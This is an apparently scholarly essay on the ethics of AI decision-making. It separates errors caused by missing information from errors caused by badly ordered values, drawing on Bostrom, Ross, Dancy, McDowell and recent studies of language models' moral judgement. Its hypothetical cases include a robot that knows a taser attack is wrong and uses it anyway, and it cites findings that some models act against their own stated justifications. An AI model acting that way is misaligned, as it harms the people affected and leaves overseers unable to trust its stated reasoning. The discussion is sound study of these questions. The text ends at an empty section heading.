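*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such a machine could understand human suffering better than any doctor and use that knowledge only to predict who might interrupt the counting.

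Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent machine that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He draws support from Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, which implies that a machine could learn a great deal about goodness without coming to want it. But he does not rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have stronger desires that override them, or might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

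A forum post, *The domain of orthogonality*, objects that if moral truths are self-motivating, many of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom describes are impossible. Bostrom had anticipated this objection, replying that a machine might plan superbly yet lack some faculty needed to fully understand moral truths. His reply defends the orthogonality thesis by using "intelligence" in a narrow sense. That sense is enough for the third premise, because an information error involves missing non-moral facts, and a machine could know all of those without grasping any moral truth.

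A more serious limitation is that the thesis is only about what is logically possible. Bostrom says it does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower claim about machines people could actually build: if they can build one with human-level intelligence, they can give it any of an extremely broad range of goals. Neither thesis can be used to predict which goals developers will choose. Language models learn facts and values partly from the same text, so their knowledge and their ordering of values might well improve together. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 had the same facts in Libert and colleagues' test and still adopted opposite policies. Finding out how far ordering improves with knowledge requires measuring how current models rank values.

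### The errors that remain

When better information prevents some of an agent's moral errors, wrongly ordered values account for a larger share of the rest, even if those values don't change. Suppose an agent makes 100 moral errors in a year, 80 from missing information and 20 from wrongly ordered values. If better records prevent three-quarters of the information errors, 20 of each kind remain, and the share due to wrongly ordered values rises from 20% to 50%. If better records prevent 95% of the information errors, wrongly ordered values account for 20 of the remaining 24, or 83%.

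These figures are invented, and the result holds only if the ordering of values improves more slowly than the information. If developers also prevented three-quarters of the priority errors, their share would stay at 20%. Under the third premise, better knowledge need not bring better ordering, but developers may still improve both. Even a growing share need not become a majority. As Ross notes, nobody can trace all the good and evil that an act goes on producing for many people, so some information errors will always remain.

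Better information can also expose bad orderings. A home-care assistant might make both of the earlier mistakes, estimating the danger at 0.1 and giving autonomy a weight of 0.6. It respects the refusal, and a reviewer who finds the hospital's letter unread will probably blame the missing information. But with this ordering, the assistant would have respected the refusal even after reading the letter. Correcting only the weights would not help either, because at an estimate of 0.1 the correct weights also favour respecting the refusal. The reviewer may therefore discover the bad ordering only after fixing the information problem.

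### Would informed and rational agents agree?

If all fully informed and rational agents would rank values alike, then knowledge and good reasoning together would correct wrongly ordered values. The philosopher Michael Smith defended a view of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that claims about what people have reason to do can be true only if all fully rational creatures would converge in what they want, and that we have some reason to be confident that they would. Sobel argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) that Smith did not adequately justify either claim.

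Even if the sand-counting machine had every relevant fact and reasoned perfectly about how to count sand, Smith could say that it was not *fully* rational. Bostrom could accept this, because he is interested in what powerful machines would do, and this one would go on counting whether or not it deserved to be called rational.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his 1994 account of how reason can criticise *intrinsic* desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. In his later work, a good agent is one with highly developed capacities to know the world and to achieve its final desires. An ideal agent would therefore want to help people have and use these capacities, and to avoid interfering with their use. These two desires can conflict in the home-care case. Calling a nurse may be the only way to keep the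 client alive and able to pursue anything, but it also interferes with what she has decided today. Agents who shared both desires would still have to rank them.

Convergence among ideal agents would weaken the case less than it seems to. It would show that one ordering of values was correct, but real machines could still depart from that ordering. Those departures would be information errors only if facts alone were enough to correct them. If ideal agents also had to reconsider what they cared about to reach the correct ordering, the departures would be priority errors.

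### What a flawed ordering is

Calling an ordering of values flawed means judging it against a standard, and philosophers disagree about what that standard could be. This disagreement affects how we judge the assistant that gives autonomy a weight of 0.6 and respects the refusal even though it has information that the missed dose is probably dangerous.

A realist such as Ross can say that the assistant misjudges which duty is really more pressing. He thought the basic duties are as much a part of the nature of the universe as the axioms of geometry, so the assistant could be wrong even if everyone approved of its choice. But he was certain only about the basic duties, and thought judgements about which one takes priority in a particular case are never more than probable opinion. He could be sure that both the refusal and the danger count, and still be unsure whether the assistant had weighed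 them wrongly.

For a relativist, the assistant's ordering is flawed only according to some moral system, such as a hospital's code or the outlook of the client's community. "The assistant acted wrongly" is short for "according to system X, the assistant acted wrongly", and a critic who judges by system Y may truthfully deny it. Podschwadek (2017) reads moral claims in roughly this way in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, though he does not conclude that all moral systems are equally valid. A relativist can still criticise an agent for violating the system it is supposed to follow, but can criticise that system only from the standpoint of another one.

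A pluralist like Berlin thinks two people can rank justice and mercy differently without either holding a false value, so a weight of 0.6 may be one of several acceptable choices. On this view, an ordering is flawed if it lies outside the acceptable range. But Berlin also believed in absolute limits on what people may do to one another, and his examples of violating them include torture, declaring people guilty without trial and ordering children to denounce their parents.

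A critic can therefore identify a bad ordering without knowing the best one. Suppose reasonable people would give autonomy any weight from 0.2 to 0.6. When the probability of danger is 0.9, they disagree about what the assistant should do, because their weights fall on both sides of the 0.47 threshold. Now suppose the client refuses a less important medicine, and the probability of danger is only 0.1. Respecting the refusal scores higher at any autonomy weight above about 0.09, so all of them would respect it. An assistant that knows the probability is 0.1 and calls a nurse anyway must give autonomy a weight below about 0.09. Everyone in the group can condemn that ordering, even if they disagree about whether the right weight is 0.3 or 0.5. The sand-counting machine is a more extreme case, because it gives human life no weight.

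Somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends, which is partly a question of who should choose a machine's values. Berlin appealed to rules that people have accepted so widely and for so long that breaking them seems inhuman. But people also widely accepted slavery for a long time, so such acceptance is an unreliable guide.

The number of priority errors also depends on the standard used. If there is one correct ordering, any departure from it that produces a wrong decision counts as an error. Errors are likely to be rarer if many orderings are acceptable, because a decision then counts only if it is wrong under every acceptable ordering. Berlin's pluralism therefore supports the second premise but makes the conclusion harder to establish.

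### Knowing the rules without endorsing them

Podschwadek describes an agent that can identify the right act and still decide against it. His example is MU14, an imaginary maintenance robot at a military facility. Its co-worker Frank, who is large, slightly drunk and in a bad mood, is blocking a doorway that MU14 needs to use. The robot has a built-in taser and three relevant beliefs:

- **Belief A:** tasering Frank would clear the doorway.
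- **Belief B:** tasering Frank is morally impermissible in this situation.
- **Belief C:** it is morally good to accept belief B as a valid judgement on belief A.

While MU14 holds all three beliefs, it leaves Frank alone. Without belief C, it would still know that its moral rules forbid using the taser, but it would no longer treat this as a reason not to use it.

Podschwadek responds to the proposal that machine ethics should ultimately aim to build morally praiseworthy agents. He argues that an agent deserves praise only if it could have acted otherwise and follows moral rules because it accepts them, rather than because it fears punishment or has no choice. A machine that can accept the rules must also be able to reject them. It might find reasons to do so, because moral rules are incomplete, fit together poorly and give no clear guidance in many situations. It might then give non-moral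 considerations somewhat more priority, as people often do, or abandon moral reasons altogether. It might also respond by improving the rules, or by accepting that they sometimes give no answer.

The flaws in the rules are a weak reason to abandon all of them. They justify distrust in cases where the rules conflict or give no answer, but the rule about Frank is clear. Podschwadek takes no position on whether anyone will build a machine that reasons this independently. If such a machine did turn amoral, its error would be hard to explain on the information view, because it would have gone wrong after learning something true about its rules.

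In the milder outcome, MU14 makes an ordinary priority error by giving too much weight to getting through the door. The amoral outcome is harder to classify. Hume wrote that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it", and an amoral MU14 would know what virtue required. If its value ordering is whatever governs its choices, moral values have zero weight. The robot has all the facts and would leave Frank alone if it gave those values their proper weight, so its failure fits the definition of a priority error. If its value ordering is instead the ranking it believes to be morally correct, that ranking is intact and the robot fails to endorse it.

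The first reading is better for classifying wrong decisions, because only the ordering that governs choices can produce them. But a failure of endorsement needs a different repair, because engineers who read MU14's moral rules, or asked it whether tasering Frank was permissible, would find nothing to correct. The ranking it gives when asked (its *stated ordering*) would be sound, and the fault would appear only in the ranking its actions imply (its *acted ordering*).

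## The view that facts and priorities cannot be told apart

An amoral MU14 would know everything relevant about Frank and taser him anyway. This description assumes that an agent's factual beliefs and its ordering of values are separate, so that either can be wrong while the other is right. Several philosophers and computer scientists give reasons to doubt this. If the two can't be separated, it makes no sense to ask how many moral errors come from each.

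### Reasons that change from case to case

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends *moral particularism*, the view that sound moral thinking does not depend on principles. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, he bases it on the *holism of reasons*, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. His first example is about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think it is blue. The appearance then gives that person no reason at all to think the thing is red, not even a weak one outweighed by stronger evidence.

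Dancy thinks moral reasons also change with context. Illegality may count against an act, but it can count in favour of one meant to protest against a law that interferes in private life. Being considerate usually makes an act better, but wiping a man's brow is no better for being considerate if he is sweating because he is torturing someone.

Ross thought that one duty could outweigh another, but that each duty always counts in the same direction. Dancy denies this, so he thinks there is no fixed ordering of values for an agent to get right or wrong. Suppose the home-care client refuses her medicine because her son has threatened her. Her refusal would normally be a reason to leave her alone, but now it is a reason to call someone. An assistant that knows about the threat and leaves her alone has judged badly. A particularist like Dancy would not describe its mistake as giving autonomy too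 much weight.

Dancy's opponents, called generalists, can reply by adding exceptions to their principles. They might say that a promise is a reason to do what was promised, unless the person was forced to make it or promised to do something immoral. Dancy answers that such a list has no obvious end. He adds that the absence of force only allows the promise to be a reason, and is not itself a reason to keep it.

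A better reply accepts holism but denies that particularism follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that context may change how a feature counts, but in regular ways that a principle can describe. Kant arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Similarly, MedEthEx stops counting a treatment's benefit once the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. That rule is sensitive to context, but people can still read it and assess whether it is a good one. Dancy objects that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". This objection matters less to someone checking a machine, who needs the principle to hold only in the situations the machine will meet.

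Particularists also deny that any finite formula combines the reasons in a case into an overall verdict. Berker (2007) objects in *Particular Reasons* that this leaves them without a coherent notion of a reason. Saying that a feature "counts in favour" of an act seems to describe what it contributes to the verdict, and that contribution is hard to explain if nothing general can be said about how reasons combine.

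Even if Dancy is right, the concept of an information error still makes sense. If the assistant did not know about the son's threat, we can ask whether it would have acted well had it known, and we can answer without a fixed ordering of values. The concept of a priority error is harder to defend, because it is defined as an error that a better ordering would correct. A particularist would have to replace priority errors with errors of judgement about particular cases, which developers could not fix by changing a ranking.

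Language models change their verdicts with context. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed the descriptions by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning strangers into the agent's family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the family version had the largest effect (12 points), whereas spelling out the benefit had the largest effect on most models.

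Agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict how a model would respond to the changes. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched the human verdict on only 35% of the originals, but its shifts tracked people's fairly closely when the new version stressed benefits or suffering (correlations of 0.52 and 0.61). This supports Dancy's warning against carrying a verdict from one case to another. But nearly all the models shifted in the same direction, which is the kind of regularity a generalist would expect. Averages can still hide exceptions in individual dilemmas.

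These shifts differ in kind. If a model learns that the hostages are its family, that is a new fact, and the model may apply the same ordering of values to it. A description of their terrified screams adds little that the model could not have guessed, but it makes the same danger more prominent.

### Seeing what is salient

Prominence of this kind is central to *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979), which compares virtue to perception because a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. McDowell imagines someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She presumably also cares about enjoying herself, so something has to explain why only her concern for her friend moved her. A ranking of concerns would explain it, but McDowell thinks nobody could write one in advance that covers every situation. Even the most carefully written moral code, applied mechanically,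 will sometimes give a result that its own author finds wrong.

McDowell explains the choice by *salience* instead. The person sees her friend's trouble, rather than the party, as the fact that matters. He says that selecting the right concern and seeing the right fact as salient are two descriptions of the same thing. If so, saying that an artificial agent overlooked what mattered and saying that it ranked its concerns badly may be two ways of describing a single error.

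McDowell also argues that when virtue clearly requires something, it *silences* the reasons against it rather than outweighing them. *Virtuous Construal* illustrates the contrast with a host who would like another piece of chocolate cake, though taking it would deprive her guests of a fair share. On the ordinary view, the cake's deliciousness is a reason to eat it, but fairness overrides that reason. On McDowell's view, it is no reason at all in this situation, and a host who has to resist temptation does not fully see the situation as a virtuous person would. If he is right, nobody could see a situation exactly as a virtuous person does and still act badly, so there would be no pure priority errors.

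The comparison with perception does not rule out principles. A fluent speaker can simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules. McDowell's example also contains a fact that can be separated from any concern. He grants, for the sake of argument, that believing a friend is in trouble might not move anyone who did not care about friends. If a man stayed at the party without that belief, and would have left at once if someone had told him his friend was in trouble, he made an information error.

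McDowell's argument has more force when an agent has received a fact but not recognised its importance, as when the home-care assistant overlooks the hospital's letter. This counts as an information error, but a critic could equally say that an assistant that cared more about the client's health would have noticed the letter. Tests of moral sensitivity can help distinguish the two kinds of error if they show that a model identifies the relevant features well but weighs them badly, or the reverse.

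### The interpretation problem

American football players once invented a formation called the "flying wedge", in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule prohibited this, and nobody could have deduced from the rules that someone would try it. It worked very well, but it was dangerous and dull to watch, and it rewarded brute strength over skill. The game's authorities banned it for these reasons, although the rules had never mentioned skill or flair.

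Badea and Artus use this case to illustrate what they call the *interpretation problem*. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they argue that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. People judged the wedge by values outside the rules. Adding a rule such as "always play artistically" would not have solved the problem, because players would have had to interpret that rule too. Tax law has the same problem. Accountants find a scheme that fits the letter of the law but defeats its purpose, legislators close the loophole, and the accountants look for another.

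A ranking of values is open to interpretation in the same way. Badea and Artus borrow an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine that puts human happiness first decides that the most efficient way to make people happy is to paralyse their faces into smiles. The machine might know every relevant fact about facial muscles, and it might be right to rank happiness first, but it is mistaken about what happiness is.

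The wedge also shows how facts can affect priorities. Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have realised how much they valued other aspects of the game until the wedge threatened them, so players asked to rank their values beforehand might have given an incomplete list. Watching a few games played with the wedge gave people new information, which changed their ranking or at least revealed it.

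A rule has endless possible interpretations, but it does not follow that agents often choose a bad one. Wittgenstein's example, which McDowell also discusses, is a man who follows the instruction "add 2" correctly up to 1000 and then continues with 1004 and 1008. Nothing in his earlier answers rules this out, but people hardly ever do it. The argument from interpretation also applies to factual terms. A nurse who records whether a patient is "in danger" has to interpret those words, but nobody concludes that her report contains no facts. If the need for interpretation were enough to erase the distinction between facts and values, it would erase most other distinctions too.

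Badea and Artus still separate instrumental mistakes from mistakes of intention, so they do not conclude that facts and priorities cannot be told apart. They are more concerned with inventive machines that can act on the world. A poker program that finds an unexpected strategy does no damage outside the game, but a similar program negotiating business deals might. Their argument gives little reason to abandon the division between facts and priorities, but it suggests that an agent can have both right and still misunderstand what one of its values requires.

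### Priorities that shape the search for facts

Priorities can also determine what an agent knows, because an agent has no reason to look for a fact that would not change its decision. Suppose the home-care assistant has the correct weights, 0.3 for autonomy and 0.7 for wellbeing, but puts the probability that the missed dose is dangerous at 0.1. It can find out for certain by phoning the pharmacy.

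If the assistant doesn't phone, it respects the refusal and expects a score of 0.93. If it phones, it expects a nine-in-ten chance of hearing that the missed dose is harmless, in which case it will respect the refusal and score 1, and a one-in-ten chance of hearing that missing it is dangerous, in which case it will call a nurse and score 0.70. Its expected score from phoning is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.97. The information is worth 0.97 − 0.93 = 0.04, so the assistant should phone unless doing so does more than 0.04 of harm on the same scale, for example by delaying its other work.

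An assistant that gives autonomy a weight of 0.6 would respect the refusal whatever the pharmacist said. It expects a score of 0.96 whether or not it phones, so it will not phone if doing so takes any effort. A reviewer would find an outdated prescription, no phone call and an untaken dose, and would probably conclude that the assistant lacked a fact. It did lack one, but its wrongly ordered values caused both that gap and the wrong decision.

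By definition, this is still a priority error. The case is more awkward when the autonomy weight is 0.45. If an assistant would respect the refusal if it did not phone, and it gives autonomy less weight than wellbeing, the value of phoning is its estimate of the danger times the gap between the two weights. Here that is 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.01. The table compares three assistants, all with an estimate of 0.1, when the dose is dangerous and the burden of phoning is 0.015.

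| Weight of autonomy | Value of phoning | Does it phone? | Decision if it knows of the danger | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.04 | Yes | Call a nurse | None |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | No | Call a nurse | Information error |
| 0.60 | 0.00 | No | Respect the refusal | Priority error |

The middle assistant makes an information error by definition, since it would have called a nurse if it had known of the danger. But it didn't know because it weighted autonomy too heavily to think the call worthwhile. Either telling it about the danger or reducing its autonomy weight to 0.3 would have prevented the error. A count of errors based on these definitions would not show the role of its priorities.

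Beliefs influence the search too. If the assistant with the correct weights had put the danger at 0.3, phoning would have been worth 0.12 to it, three times as much as before. An assistant with correct values may therefore fail to ask because it is too confident that nothing is wrong. A language model could show the same pattern without doing this arithmetic. It might learn to ask fewer questions about things that seldom affect what it does.

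### Principles that generate factual tests

If values must guide the search for facts, designers can at least make that guidance explicit. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) proposes that a machine's ethical principles should turn each plan of action into a *test proposition*, a statement that has to be true for the plan to be ethical. The machine then uses observation to determine whether the statement is true. This respects Hume's Law, because the principles come from ethical theory and the machine learns only facts from its observations, which can include facts about what people value.

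One of their principles is that an agent's reasons must be consistent with everyone acting on the same reasons. Suppose a man steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. The test proposition is that he could rationally believe he would still get away with it if everyone with those reasons stole. Shops would then install security measures, so the proposition is false and the theft is unethical. A researcher could check how shops would respond by asking their owners. By the same principle, it is unethical for an ambulance driver to use the siren on every trip to arrive sooner, if other drivers would ignore sirens once ambulances used them all the time.

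Another principle requires the act that can be expected to do the most good. In some parts of the world, other drivers expect a driver to pull into heavy traffic without waiting for a gap, and they make room, but elsewhere this could cause a crash. Dancy might cite pulling out this way as a feature whose significance varies with context. For Kim and colleagues, the principle stays the same and only the facts vary, and a machine that misjudged local driving habits would make an ordinary information error.

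Setting up the scheme's test still requires judgement. Kim and colleagues describe a woman who starts to cross the road to a bus stop without noticing a car. A passer-by who pulls her back does not violate her autonomy, because her plan was to cross only if no cars were coming. But someone has to decide that this was her plan. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that whether coercion violates autonomy depends on exactly how one formulates the plans, so the interpretation problem arises here too.

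The principles also determine which facts the machine can ignore. In another of their cases, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. They conclude that the driver must brake, because failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, whereas braking might leave the driver behind unhurt. Even a small chance of that is enough, so a machine following this reasoning would not need to estimate how likely the rear-end crash was, though many people would consider that important. Priorities still shape the search for facts under this scheme, but an engineer could read the principle and object to it.

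### Misapplied norms as a third source of error

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, draw a different distinction, between having human-like values and applying norms correctly. They define two problems:

- **The moral value problem:** for a moral question *q*, predict P(*j* | *q*, *π*), the distribution of judgements *j* that a population *π* would give.
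- **The moral norm problem:** for a question *q* and a moral theory *T*, produce a judgement *j* and a justification *r*, where *r* validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* applied to the morally relevant features of *q*.

Kierans and colleagues call these problems independent. A model might match public opinion without being able to justify any of its answers, or reason flawlessly from a theory that most of the public rejects. Their example is a model that treats harm as morally important. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total. Knowing that the model treats harm as important is therefore not enough to predict its decisions.

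An agent can have the facts needed to solve the norm problem and still go wrong. Suppose the home-care assistant has the correct weights and knows that missing the dose is probably dangerous, but takes "wellbeing" to mean freedom from distress this evening. Respecting the refusal then scores 1 for wellbeing even if missing the dose is dangerous, for a total of 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.00. Calling a nurse scores at most 0.70. Learning more about the danger would not change the decision, nor would giving autonomy a different positive weight. In the decision model, the mistake is in *u*ᵥ(*a*, *s*), the term for how well an act serves a value, so it seems to be neither an information error nor a priority error.

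The assistant's error can be redescribed as either a missing fact or a wrong priority. If the developers meant "health" by "wellbeing", and the assistant would have acted on this had it known, then it lacked a fact about its instructions. Or a critic could divide wellbeing into health and comfort and say that the assistant gave health a weight of zero. But an assistant might know that health is what counts and that a missed dose endangers it, and still conclude that respecting the refusal is best for the client's health. That assistant has the facts and the right priorities but draws the wrong conclusion from them. Misapplying a norm is therefore a third source of error.

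It is harder to establish how often language models do this. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) collected arguments from encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave 12 models either an argument's premises and asked for its conclusion, or its conclusion and asked for its premises. They scored the answers by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of a model's answers that are correct) with *recall* (the share of the correct answers that it found). The models scored only 0.39 to 0.51 out of 1.

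Much of this apparent failure came from answer format. Models often listed several conclusions when the scoring allowed only one. A model that lists four, including the right one, has perfect recall but a precision of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Some models also split a compound claim into two correct halves and received no credit for either. When Kierans and colleagues told models how many premises to give, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. Each of the five models in the follow-up experiments reached 0.65 to 0.68 under its best conditions. Choosing those conditions afterwards inflates these scores, but a single improved format for all five models still raised their average from 0.51 to 0.58.

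The remaining gap may reflect poor reasoning or further faults in the scoring. The language model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with a human grader, and no human experts took the test for comparison. High scores would also be ambiguous. Without the source passage, the models scored only slightly worse, and often better, which suggests they already knew these standard arguments. A model that can recall why consequentialists reject a rule may still misapply consequentialism to an unfamiliar patient's case.

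## Whether machines can be morally competent at all

A model that recalls the right argument but misapplies it to a patient may lack *moral competence*, the ability to recognise, understand and act on moral reasons. Whether machines can have this ability affects how their errors should be interpreted. A nurse might let a client refuse a dose because the hospital never sent her the letter saying that a changed prescription makes missing it dangerous. She may still be an excellent judge of what her clients need. If she reads the letter and decides that the refusal matters more than the danger, people will doubt her judgement. Priority errors therefore seem to count against moral competence in a way that information errors do not.

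Whether machines can be morally competent also affects how firmly anyone can classify their errors. Calling a mistake an information error assumes that the agent responds to facts in a stable way. If a machine only imitates moral talk, telling it about a danger might change its decision when the warning is worded one way but not another.

### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of morality

Philosophers make a similar distinction when they ask what excuses a wrong act. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, describes Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, believing it is sugar. Anne may be blameless because her ignorance was of a non-moral fact. Philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance can excuse in the same way.

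Gideon Rosen thinks people who do wrong without believing it wrong are blameless, provided they have not mismanaged their beliefs. Michael Zimmerman defended a similar position in 1997. *Excuse without Exculpation* discusses Rosen's example of a slaveholder in biblical times, who may have had no good reason to question what everyone around him accepted. People expect one another to be morally competent, the argument goes, but not to be moral visionaries. If the slaveholder's ignorance was blameless, it would be a mistake to be angry at him for owning slaves.

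Harman replies that many wrongdoers are blameworthy even though they believe their acts are permissible and have managed their moral beliefs properly. She holds that moral ignorance involves caring too little about the features that make an act wrong. The slaveholder presumably knew that his slaves suffered and could not leave, and on her view he gave those facts too little weight. Her later paper *Ethics Is Hard* discusses people who have thought a reasonable amount about morality and still hold a false moral view.

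This dispute is about blame, so much of it does not carry over to machines. When Snoswell and colleagues say what a language model ought to do, they mean that a failure to do it could justify blaming the model's user or developer. Rosen's condition then applies to those people, and the question is whether they took reasonable care over the values the model learned.

Harman's diagnosis applies better to machines. If the home-care assistant hasn't read a letter, that tells us little about how it will treat its next client, but an autonomy weight of 0.6 will affect every client who refuses something important. This is true whoever is to blame. The assistant learned its weights in training and could not have chosen others. That would fully excuse a person, but nobody should let the assistant work unsupervised.

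Rosen's slaveholder also complicates the contrast between missing information and wrongly ordered values. If competence requires only what people can reasonably expect of someone in his position, he may have been competent even though his values were terribly ordered. This defence applies poorly to language models, because their training text contains arguments both for and against slavery.

### The sceptical case

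A 2024 article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* argues that neither agents that follow rules nor agents that learn from examples can have full moral sensitivity. The difficulty with rules, which McDowell raised, is that no code written in advance covers every situation. Learning from examples is unreliable because the same examples fit more than one rule, as in Wittgenstein's "add 2" case. An assistant trained on cases in which good nurses respected refusals might learn to respect competent refusals or to obey whatever the client said last. People usually take the intended lesson from such cases because they share needs and reactions that a machine lacks. *Limitations of Computational Morality* expresses similar doubts about every approach, including neural networks, and adds that nobody can decide whether AI could improve people morally without first settling what moral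 competence is.

These arguments show that a machine can generalise wrongly, but not how often it will. Language models have also learned from far more than labelled moral cases, so the older picture of an agent trained on such examples describes them only roughly.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously that nobody has yet shown that a model is morally competent. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, explains their reasoning with help from a co-author, the philosopher Joshua May. They distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Studies have found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist,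 but this is evidence of performance rather than competence.

One difficulty is that models may only be imitating moral competence, which Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. Models have learned the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them, so they may give good answers from memory. Haas and colleagues propose adversarial questions that models cannot have seen and cannot answer well by guessing what the questioner wants to hear, such as one involving artificial insemination and tangled family relationships. They would also repeat each scenario in different wordings and formats, because researchers have found that models can give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it is multiple-choice or open-ended.

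Haas and colleagues call a further difficulty *moral multidimensionality*, meaning that many considerations can bear on a case and their relevance depends on context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. They therefore want test questions with many replaceable details, some morally relevant and some not, to see which ones change a model's answer.

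The last difficulty they raise is pluralism. Norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, and no question, however clever, can avoid this. They suggest that a global initiative may have to develop separate tests for different cultures. May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers some evidence that models imitate moral reasoning. The explanations given by 13 models nearly always fell into the top two of six stages on a scale of moral development, where people appeal to general principles. Humans show roughly the reverse pattern. Neither a model's size nor the style of prompt made much difference, and the paper calls the result *moral ventriloquism*. However, a model trained on educated prose would probably sound like this whether or not it was competent. It is more worrying that some models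 chose actions that did not match their own justifications.

Some sceptics hold that moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current language models do not meet that standard, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). May's definition is less demanding, since a machine could respond to the right considerations without caring about anyone.

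### What most tests leave out

Snoswell and colleagues' review of 69 papers supports the complaint that existing tests cannot establish competence. Sixty-six of the papers used a fixed set of cases, which may have been in newer models' training data. Nearly all the papers presented scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant features. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. Only one paper gave models a raw stream of information to sort through, and only three tested whether models could recognize when they needed more information.

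Such tests reveal little about information errors, because the researchers supply the facts. An assistant that would overlook the hospital's letter in a pile of post might do very well on a paragraph that mentions only the letter.

Justifications have had more attention. Researchers in 33 of the papers asked for them, but none of them investigated whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict. The review covers only papers found by July 2025.

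Snoswell and colleagues would look for a *reasonable* agent, one that reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. The last condition allows an agent to be competent but misinformed. For example, an assistant that respects a refusal because the hospital never sent its letter makes a reasonable mistake, and a supervisor who knows this can predict when it will happen again.

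### Lazar's case for partial competence

The philosopher Seth Lazar, a co-author of that review, used to be more pessimistic than most of these sceptics. He recalls in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) that until about mid-2022 he mostly thought machine ethics was a waste of time as a technical field, because no system had the perception that even basic moral skill requires. Language models changed his mind, and he now thinks they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

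His optimism depends on a distinction between *analytical* and *practical* competence. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Practical competence is the disposition to take those actions. A person can know what is right and be disinclined to do it, or act well without being able to explain why. MU14, the maintenance robot, would have analytical competence without practical competence if it knew that tasering Frank was wrong and did it anyway.

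Lazar also distinguishes *local* competence, reasoning well about a single case, from *global* competence, reasoning coherently across many cases. He is increasingly confident that current systems have local analytical competence, and he suspects that nothing fundamental prevents them from acquiring the rest. Part of his evidence comes from his group's studies of how well models pick out relevant features in written cases. He found the group's studies of refusal and coherence less encouraging.

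He considers coherence the most important part of global competence. Coherence also partly answers the worry about imitation. A model can easily produce a plausible argument for either side of one dilemma, but if its judgements about hundreds of cases also have to fit together, its arguments are more likely to reflect what will guide its behaviour. Coherence matters most in situations unlike those in the training data, where an incoherent agent's past judgements are a poor guide to what it will do.

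The case for practical competence is much weaker. Snoswell and colleagues say that models understand morality far better than they behave, and that their understanding does not predict their behaviour. Lazar points to the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, across a wide range of domains. He suspects that the underlying models could reason effectively about those domains and work out how to act responsibly in them. But skill at writing code could also explain that success.

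Lazar judges competence by reasonableness, and he admits that this standard allows some unattractive views, such as a libertarianism that builds all of morality on selfish non-interference. He accepts this for ordinary people but doubts that it is good enough for a superintelligent machine. Even so, he would rather hold such a machine to principles that those under its power could not reasonably reject, as liberals do with the state, than train it on one demanding account of moral truth. On his account, an agent can be competent and still order its values in a way that many people find objectionable. A priority error counts against its competence only if the ordering behind it is unreasonable.

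### The dispute over MoReBench

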